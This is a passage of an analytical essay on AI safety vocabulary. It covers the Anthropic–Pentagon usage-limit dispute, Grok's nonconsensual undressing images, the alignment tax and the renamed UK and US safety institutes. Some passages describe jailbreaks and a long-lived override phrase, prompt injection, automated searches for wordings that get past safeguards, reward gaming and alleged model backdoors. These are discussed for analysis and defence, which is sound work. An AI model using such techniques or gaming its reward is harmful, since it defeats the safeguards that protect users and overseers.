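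The government portrayed Anthropic as a company giving orders to the army. Trump accused it of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said the company wanted "veto power" over military operations.

Neither "guardrail" nor "veto" describes the clause very well. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced the two limits through safeguards built into Claude. Lin, however, found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government's version of Claude kept some of the usual training, but its monitoring system could only record risk scores, not block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. A driver who ignores a guardrail hits it, but if the department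 had broken its promise to follow the clause, Anthropic might never have known.

For the same reason, Anthropic could not have stopped an operation. The department's best evidence for a veto is Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, his objection is understandable, because no commander wants to phone a supplier during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

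### Who should set the limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. It argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. It said such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and Amodei said the company had offered to help make them more reliable. It opposed mass surveillance, arguing that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

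The first argument is the stronger one for a supplier to make. A manufacturer knows what its product can withstand, and customers expect it to tell them, as they expect a crane to come with a load limit. The second argument is about what the law should allow, on which a company has no more authority than anyone else. Amodei seems to accept part of this. An editor's note in The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript of an interview with him, describes him as arguing that Congress should set formal limits. Until Congress does, he holds that Anthropic needn't sell its product for a use it considers dangerous.

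The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January told the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for a think tank founded by former Trump officials, adds that a military that depends on an AI system can't plan properly if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it. This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker one to punish Anthropic, which repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

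### From a contract clause to a security threat

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

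Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

The 2010 law that Hegseth cited defines the security term "supply chain risk" as the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or subvert it in some other way. To fit that definition, Michael described Claude in a four-page memorandum as "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. He was thus treating restrictions that the press called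 guardrails as evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

Lin ruled against the government on 27 August, holding that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the 2010 law. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's increasing hostility "through the press". Lin also said the department was free to choose another AI vendor.

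A second case went the other way. The department had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose challenges go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the exclusion.

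On 25 September those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion, and Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a national security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That doesn't fully contradict what Lin found, because Anthropic can't change a model that the department is already running but does train the replacement. The judges differed over how much evidence of bad intent the government needs before it can treat that influence as a threat.

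On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

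Calling the clause a "guardrail" made it sound like equipment that Anthropic could raise or lower, which may have made it harder for readers to see that the two sides were arguing about a promise. The word probably didn't cause the dispute, since the department objected to the clause itself and would presumably have done so under any name.

### Grok and "lapses in safeguards"

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on his social network, X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users discovered they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

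On 2 January, a post from Grok's account attributed the images of children to "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's replies, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI chose the phrase, but news organisations widely reported it as an explanation. A lapse implies that a barrier was in place and briefly failed. Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that those who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

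Critics replied that xAI had built Grok to allow such images. The company had launched an image generator in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and it promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals. A plain request often worked without a jailbreak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January X made its first major change, limiting Grok's image generation on the network to paying customers. This was not much of a guardrail, because anyone who paid could still use the feature. Less than a week later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The speed of that change suggests that xAI could have prevented many of the images from the start.

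The critics have the better explanation for the pictures of adults. For the pictures of children, "lapse" may fairly describe what xAI intended, since its rules prohibited such pictures and nobody has shown that it wanted them. But it is still a poor excuse, because a company that lets strangers undress people in photographs can foresee that some of those people will be under 18, and in product liability a foreseeable misuse counts against the maker.

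Regulators mostly focused on the company's decisions. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and Malaysia's communications regulator objected that X relied on users to report bad images instead of addressing risks in the tool's design. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include assessing the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to the service. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to xAI on 16 January demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. On 26 January, the European Commission began proceedings over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before deploying Grok's image features in the EU.

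### Leashes instead of guardrails

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum propose the leash as a metaphor, which includes a person holding it. They object that regulators would need to know in advance where the road goes to put up a fixed barrier, but AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to map. Even if regulators banned developers from using race as a variable, for example, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes. A guardrail also protects people without anyone's help once it is installed, so the word suggests that a company's job is finished when the safeguard is in place.

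Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only while someone holds the other end. A bigger dog in a more crowded playground needs a stronger leash. Under this kind of regulation, the law requires a company to manage its own risks continuously. The company has to work out what could go wrong, write a plan, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan, while regulators or auditors inspect its work. Governments already regulate food safety and toxic chemicals this way, and studies have found that this reduced foodborne illness and toxic air pollution. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems and bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring by governments.

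Coglianese and Crum also describe three ways a dog can go wrong. Its owner may have trained it to bite or trained it badly, or it may ignore commands. "Lapses in safeguards" suggests bad training. The critics' account of Grok is closer to an owner who advertised a dog as less well behaved than others and then let strangers give it orders. In either case the owner is responsible, so the dog metaphor assigns responsibility better than "guardrail" does. British and European law had already adopted much of this approach by requiring X to assess risks before it launched a feature. The metaphor leaves out the stranger who tells the dog to attack, though, and the people who asked for these pictures deserve some of the blame.

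The leash metaphor is less helpful about the remedy. A leash works when its holder wants to restrain the dog, but a company that regards a feature as a selling point may write a risk plan that permits it. A flat ban on sexual images of real people who haven't consented is clearer and easier to enforce. Coglianese and Crum accept that fixed rules can work alongside a leash when the danger is well defined, and suggest that the law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself.

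Their own example of a self-driving car shows another weakness. In Arizona in 2018, a test vehicle detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but it couldn't identify what she was. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum think an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That may be true, but the accident is also a reminder that people are bad at staying alert when the system they hold on a leash rarely needs correcting.

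It is hard to say who would hold the leash in the Pentagon dispute. Only the department could see how it was using Claude, so continuous oversight would have fallen to the customer that Anthropic wanted to restrain. If Anthropic had held the leash, this would have resembled the real-time phone call that Michael objected to. A fixed ban on two uses is less work for both sides because nobody has to approve individual operations. But someone still has to check that the department is complying, and Anthropic had no way to do so.

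## The alignment tax: counting safety as a cost

xAI promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, betting that some customers see safeguards as a drawback. AI researchers call this drawback the alignment tax.

### Where the term came from

According to Wiktionary, the earliest known use of *alignment tax* is in a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that is competent and having one that reliably tries to do what he wants. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

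Yudkowsky had put a number on the idea in 2017 without calling it a tax. In *Aligning adds time*, on the Alignment Forum, he compared a project that cuts every corner with one careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of producing an aligned AI. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He drew on ordinary engineering, arguing that rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded, and that NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. He was estimating the time needed to build a superintelligence, which is a very different measure from a loss of a few points on a benchmark.

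Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. A comment on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, notes that his diagram of the field treats improving our ability to pay the tax as one of two main jobs for AI strategy and policy.

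According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax. At the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The entry also warns that "tax" can mislead, because much of it is developers' time, computing power or lost performance, not money.

The word "tax" also misleads by making safety look like a deduction from a finished product and suggesting that a competitor might avoid paying. Real taxes are compulsory and pay for public services, but nobody collects the alignment tax, so it is closer to a voluntary contribution. It falls on the developer who takes care, as if a factory called its chimney filters a clean-air tax, whereas a real pollution tax falls on the polluter.

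### Two formulas and a cost they miss

One way to calculate the tax is from test scores:

capability tax = (score before − score after) ÷ score before

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 76 afterwards, the capability tax is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. The other way is to ask what it would take to win those points back:

resource tax = extra compute or money needed to reach the old score ÷ amount needed before

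If the original model needed 1.0 units of computing power to score 80 and the safer one needs 1.1, the resource tax is 10%.

One figure can be small and the other large for the same model, because scores don't rise in proportion to computing power. On a test where more computing helps a lot, a developer might recover four points with little extra computing. On another, recovering them might require doubling the computing, or might be impossible. The size of the capability tax also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. A model whose score falls from 80 to 76 out of 100 gives 5% fewer right answers but 20% more wrong ones, 24 instead of 20.

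Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, found it more natural to measure the tax in resources because they translate into money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he gives the example of an aligned model that has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model, which is a 100% tax. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as he did in the first example, gives 30%.

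Leike also counts the expense of development and the delay before launch. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it reused data and code.

Neither formula records the burden on users whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked. A safeguard that blocks 2% of a million such requests causes 20,000 refusals, yet the model's test scores may not change, because the questions in a maths test seldom look dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) criticises standard evaluations for this reason and tests models with requests that sound dangerous but are safe. Its main subject is how unevenly these refusals fall across languages, which an average can hide. If 900,000 of the million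 requests were in English, with 1% blocked, and the other 100,000 were in a language with 11% blocked, the overall rate would still be 2%. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 also blocked harmless requests, and the company published no figure for these refusals.

### What researchers measured from 2021 to 2023

An early test found almost no alignment tax in large models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried a very mild intervention, placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request so that the model would imitate a helpful assistant. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, large models did about as well with the conversations as without them. Small models did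 worse, presumably because the extra text interfered with the task.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, went further and retrained GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewarding the model for the kind of answer that contractors preferred. The model got worse at two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. They called this decline an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during RLHF, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

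Those tests measured only part of what had changed. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When asked to work only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. If following instructions counts as a capability, the training produced a large gain.

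Lin and colleagues studied the losses more thoroughly in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF harmed translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF worked best.

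### Reasoning models

The largest losses on record come from reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, using two different sets of examples. In the DirectRefusal set, the model refuses after a short, fixed train of thought, while in SafeChain it reasons at length before answering. The table gives scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test at doctoral level, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. The capability tax is calculated from the published scores.

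| Model | Safety examples | GPQA score | Capability tax | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 40% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 12% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 27% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.6 | 2% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.9 | 30% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
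| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 16% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but their results don't quite support that. LIMO32B lost 16% of its score with SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost almost nothing, but it didn't become much safer either. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own reasoning.

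The training was also crude. It consisted of five passes through a set of harmful questions, without the ordinary problems that OpenAI had mixed in three years earlier to preserve its model's other skills. For s1.1-32B, it took 10 minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. The model lost many points after very little training, and a company that put more computing into the training might well lose fewer.

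Some of the safety is also of doubtful value. Huang and colleagues use what the f-word is in Spanish as their example of a harmful question. Refusing to answer it is arguably a false positive.

The name "safety tax" also covers only half of what Huang and colleagues found. Before any safety training, the training that taught s1.1-32B to reason had raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, which could just as well be called a reasoning tax on safety. They report this loss prominently, but they use the model after reasoning training as the baseline for calculating the safety tax.

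### Newer definitions and measurements

Researchers still disagree about whether the alignment tax is a loss by definition. The 2025 survey of trustworthiness defines the safety tax by saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which rules out a gain in advance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after training from the score before, so a gain appears as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) counts only drops in reasoning as a tax, so it would report an improvement as zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (June 2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming an unavoidable loss, which is the better practice because whether a loss occurs is an empirical question.

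Several teams have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews their methods, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. Another team got a better balance with shorter reasoning in the safety examples, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain why DirectRefusal did so much damage.

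*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of capability when alignment work starts earlier. The researchers added synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns language, instead of relying only on correcting the model afterwards. This made the model better aligned, and they describe the effect on its general capabilities as marginal.

Researchers can also compare finished models. If safety always reduced capability, the safer models in a company's range should tend to be the weaker ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) found no such pattern. Within companies, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on a measure of misalignment and +0.26 on resistance to jailbreaks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This suggests that a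 company's choices matter a good deal, but the sample was small, with about 20 models in the jailbreak comparison. The comparison also leaves out what a company spent to avoid losing capability, so a developer with a high resource tax may have no capability tax to report.

### The case for a negative tax

In the March 2023 blog post *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, beren argued that constraints are often what make an AI system worth buying. After its initial training, a model can produce almost any text, most of it useless to a customer. Training it further to follow instructions greatly narrows what it will write, and people pay for the result. In beren's view, some capabilities would be no loss at all, such as making plans that run for billions of years.

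*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, takes this further, pointing out that the leading AI companies all use RLHF because it improves their products, including some companies that may care little about alignment. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper on RLHF, which found that alignment training improved large models, while those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters showed an alignment tax. This fits the pattern Askell and colleagues had found with their sample conversations.

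One good objection from readers of the post was that RLHF teaches a model both to help and to decline. If the raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be no less capable, so the refusals may still carry an alignment tax even when the training as a whole improves the model. The InstructGPT results can't settle this, because they mostly concern how well the model follows instructions, and a model that does this well is a better product but may also be more useful to a poisoner.

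Another reader pointed out that money spent on alignment could have gone elsewhere. If spending a million dollars on alignment training raises a score by two points, and spending it on other training would have raised the score by five, the company has still given up three points.

A third objection, which returns to Yudkowsky's concern, is that a very powerful AI might still be harder to build safely than dangerously, even if alignment research improves today's products on average. Leike makes a related point about delay, that more capable models will at some stage need new alignment methods. There is therefore good evidence of a negative tax for teaching chatbots to follow instructions and weaker evidence for teaching them to refuse, but this evidence is of little use for predicting how large the tax will be for much more powerful systems.

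### Who pays, and who might undercut them

When a model refuses to help a would-be poisoner, the person it protects may never have heard of the company that made it. The company pays for the safeguard, and a nurse with an innocent question about lethal doses may go without an answer. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax, the counterpart to what it calls a "windfall", as an investment that a company expects to help align powerful future AI but that reduces the company's own profits over the next 3 to 12 months. This definition counts only the company's loss, so a safeguard could be worth far more to society than it costs and still be a tax.

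The best defence of the word "tax" is that the company makes the decision, so its own loss is most likely to affect its choice. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch models. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He added that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

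Beren expected less pressure, predicting that the race between Google and OpenAI would soon settle into "a cosy and slow oligopoly". That forecast now looks wrong, since FAR.AI compared safeguards on competing models from four companies in July 2026. But FAR.AI's results suggest that Leike was a little too pessimistic. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were far harder to jailbreak than the other two, so those companies evidently accepted the alignment tax of stronger safeguards, whatever its size.

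A developer can also pay the tax on only some tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes keeping expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run, using it for every task would add 900% to the bill, but using it for 1% of tasks would add only 9%. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. Classifiers already screen requests for danger, and they miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones.

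Competition matters less when the AI isn't for sale. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research. If that work would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, an alignment tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11% of that amount.

### The tax in policy arguments

A government could require every developer to meet the same safety standard, so that domestic competitors couldn't skip the work. Beren recommends this and notes that other industries, such as nuclear power, already operate under much heavier rules. The alignment tax would then be much more like a real tax. The obvious objection, which is powerful in Washington, is that the standard wouldn't bind foreign developers.

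AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay from early 2025, argues against describing alignment as a tax. AE Studio, which does alignment research, had been meeting lawmakers just as Vice President JD Vance was urging governments to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of "AI safety". The essay states that "on balance, alignment is not a cost" and warns that support for the research may fade if its advocates keep presenting it as one. It compares alignment to the design of the F-16, a fighter whose light weight looked like a handicap but turned out to be an advantage. It proposes grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts for companies that adopt good alignment methods, with no penalty for those that don't.

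The essay supports its claim with ten research papers, but some of them are weak evidence. Several describe ways of getting better answers to maths problems, which most people wouldn't call safety. Another, by Lin and colleagues, is about shrinking a loss. AE Studio also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was asking for more public money for research like its own. A LessWrong post dated 22 February 2025 has the same title with "clean energy" in place of "military-grade engineering", which suggests the comparison was chosen to suit the audience.

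No law, contract or product launch is known to have depended on the phrase "alignment tax". The closest thing to a documented effect is in research, where Ouyang and colleagues used the term for InstructGPT's performance losses and changed their training method to reduce them, though they would probably have done so without the term. *Alignment Pretraining* advises developers of safety techniques that companies are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax, and several recent papers aim mainly to reduce it. Company leaders can make the same argument without the term, as Sam Altman did in October 2025 when he explained why OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions.

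## Safety institutes renamed as security institutes

Like AE Studio, the British and US governments changed their vocabulary in the first half of 2025. On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on 3 June the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test AI models, and both date from November 2023, when governments readily used the term "AI safety". People who work on safety mostly try to prevent harm from accidents and bad design, while people who work on security assume that somebody is trying to cause harm. If the names matter, the institutes should have started looking for different things after the change.

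### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after an AI summit in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the official reason as a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The institute was also to work with the defence ministry's laboratory, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

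Yet Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security.

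This is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch, when the government promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the new focus "a significant departure" from that mandate. Kyle still removed a subject from the institute's remit, though he may have been right about its practice, since much of its early testing concerned weapons, hacking and models' ability to act on their own.

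The institute's later work is broader than its new name suggests. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published that December, covers hacking and biology but also includes a survey in which a third of British respondents said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Emotional dependence on a chatbot involves no attacker, so the institute evidently kept at least one subject that the word "security" would seem to exclude. It did drop bias, but the government had announced that explicitly rather than implying it through the new name.

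### What the United States changed

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a very different reason in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and declared that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This exaggerates the old institute's power. It couldn't regulate anyone, and it worked through guidelines and voluntary testing agreements. CAISI uses the same methods and is still part of NIST, the standards agency.

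The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but much of CAISI's task list is security work. It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and looks for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick also made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of AI standards. The five focus areas for CAISI that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026 did not mention the people who use AI, though a safety institute's probably would have. They were: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

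Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

CAISI's work gives some support to both. Before the renaming, according to a list of publications from NIST, the institute had issued draft guidelines and tested a model jointly with its British counterpart. Afterwards it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of this was ordinary security testing. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But CAISI also tested for political bias, a subject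 that might have seemed unwelcome after Lutnick's remarks on censorship but had returned as a security matter, at least when the bias was foreign. It counted how often each model repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's.

CAISI continued testing models in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI would examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. ExecutiveGov describes other projects, including standards for AI agents and a partnership with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to test a system while keeping data confidential. CAISI also tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the government let the model return. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI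 safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

### Accidents and adversaries

A parent might ask a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler and get an adult's dose in reply. Nobody wanted this to happen. The developer can train the model on better medical material, have doctors check its answers, and teach it to ask for the child's weight or refer the parent to a pharmacist. The developer should also warn the public immediately, because a parent who knows about the mistake can avoid it.

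If a criminal asks a model for help shutting down a hospital's computers, an accurate answer is dangerous, so making the model more knowledgeable makes things worse. The developer needs the model to refuse and staff to notice if the same person keeps trying. The hospital should also repair its weaknesses, in case the criminal finds help elsewhere. Until it does, a public warning that described them in detail could help other criminals.

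Error rates also matter differently for accidents and attacks. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, a million questions will produce about 100 dangerous answers, and halving the error rate will prevent about 50 of them. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an attacker can have a program try wordings until one works, then reuse that wording. Halving that rate roughly doubles the length of the search but may prevent no harm. An average is therefore a reasonable measure of success against accidents, but attacks also require a threat model, because the result depends on how long the attacker can keep searching.

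### What computer security can teach

The case for the security view is that its practitioners have decades of experience with opponents who adapt. They expect any single defence to fail, so they build several, and they have working procedures for disclosing flaws. An AI developer who starts from scratch will probably repeat mistakes security practitioners have already made.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies the experience of computer security to safety training. It compares prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker uses a bug to alter a program's memory and may get the computer to treat data as commands. Programs in older languages such as C are especially prone to this. Engineers have worked on the problem for decades, but such errors still account for about 70% of reported software flaws. The lasting remedies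 are to prove the code correct, which is very hard, or to use a language such as Rust that prevents most such errors. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream. If the comparison holds, patching each attack as it appears will never be enough, and developers will need a design that separates the instructions from the user's text.

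Williams-King and colleagues also argue that defenders lose an arms race when attacks take much less effort than defences. For 22 months, one stock phrase could override developers' hidden instructions in OpenAI's models. The researchers predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. That prediction now looks a little too pessimistic, because Fable 5 held up well in FAR.AI's tests. It relies heavily on added classifiers, the kind of late addition the researchers distrust. Still, such defences have made attacks harder without ending them.

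Williams-King and colleagues use internet routing as an example of a system whose protection had to be added late. Its designers did not build in a way to check the routes that networks announce, so a dishonest operator can announce a false one and divert other people's traffic. They compare this operator to a model that games its reward by scoring well in training without doing what its developer wanted. In both cases, they recommend checking the result independently.

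For systems whose failure could be catastrophic, they recommend formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees about what a system can do. They note that NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and achieves 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four bugs in total. At the rate they give for ordinary professional software, the program would have 6,000 to 20,000. But a proof requires an exact statement of what must never happen. Engineers can write one for much software, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice.

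### Harms without an attacker

The main objection to the security view is that AI can harm people without anyone intending it. Kyle's list of serious risks includes a fraudster using AI to impersonate a bank, but it omits a bank whose AI turns people down because of their race, which could easily harm more people. Kyle told Parliament that his department handled bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. That is better than dropping the subject, but a competition is a poor substitute for an institute that can test leading models before release.

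Emotional dependence raises the same problem. A tester looking only for criminals would have had no reason to study Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT.

Critics also worry about secrecy and the interests of the state. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, read the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems have cyber vulnerabilities. An institute that works closely with a defence ministry might hesitate to publish a flaw in a model the ministry uses. Secrecy is sometimes right, such as when a report would teach people to build a weapon, but withholding a finding that a model gives bad medical advice only endangers patients.

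So far, the institutes' names have been a poor guide to their secrecy. The British institute added "security" to its name and kept publishing, while the American one dropped "safety" without adding "security" and later stopped publishing its research. White House control seems to explain that halt better than the change of name does, although ABC's report doesn't establish the reason.

### When the danger comes from the model

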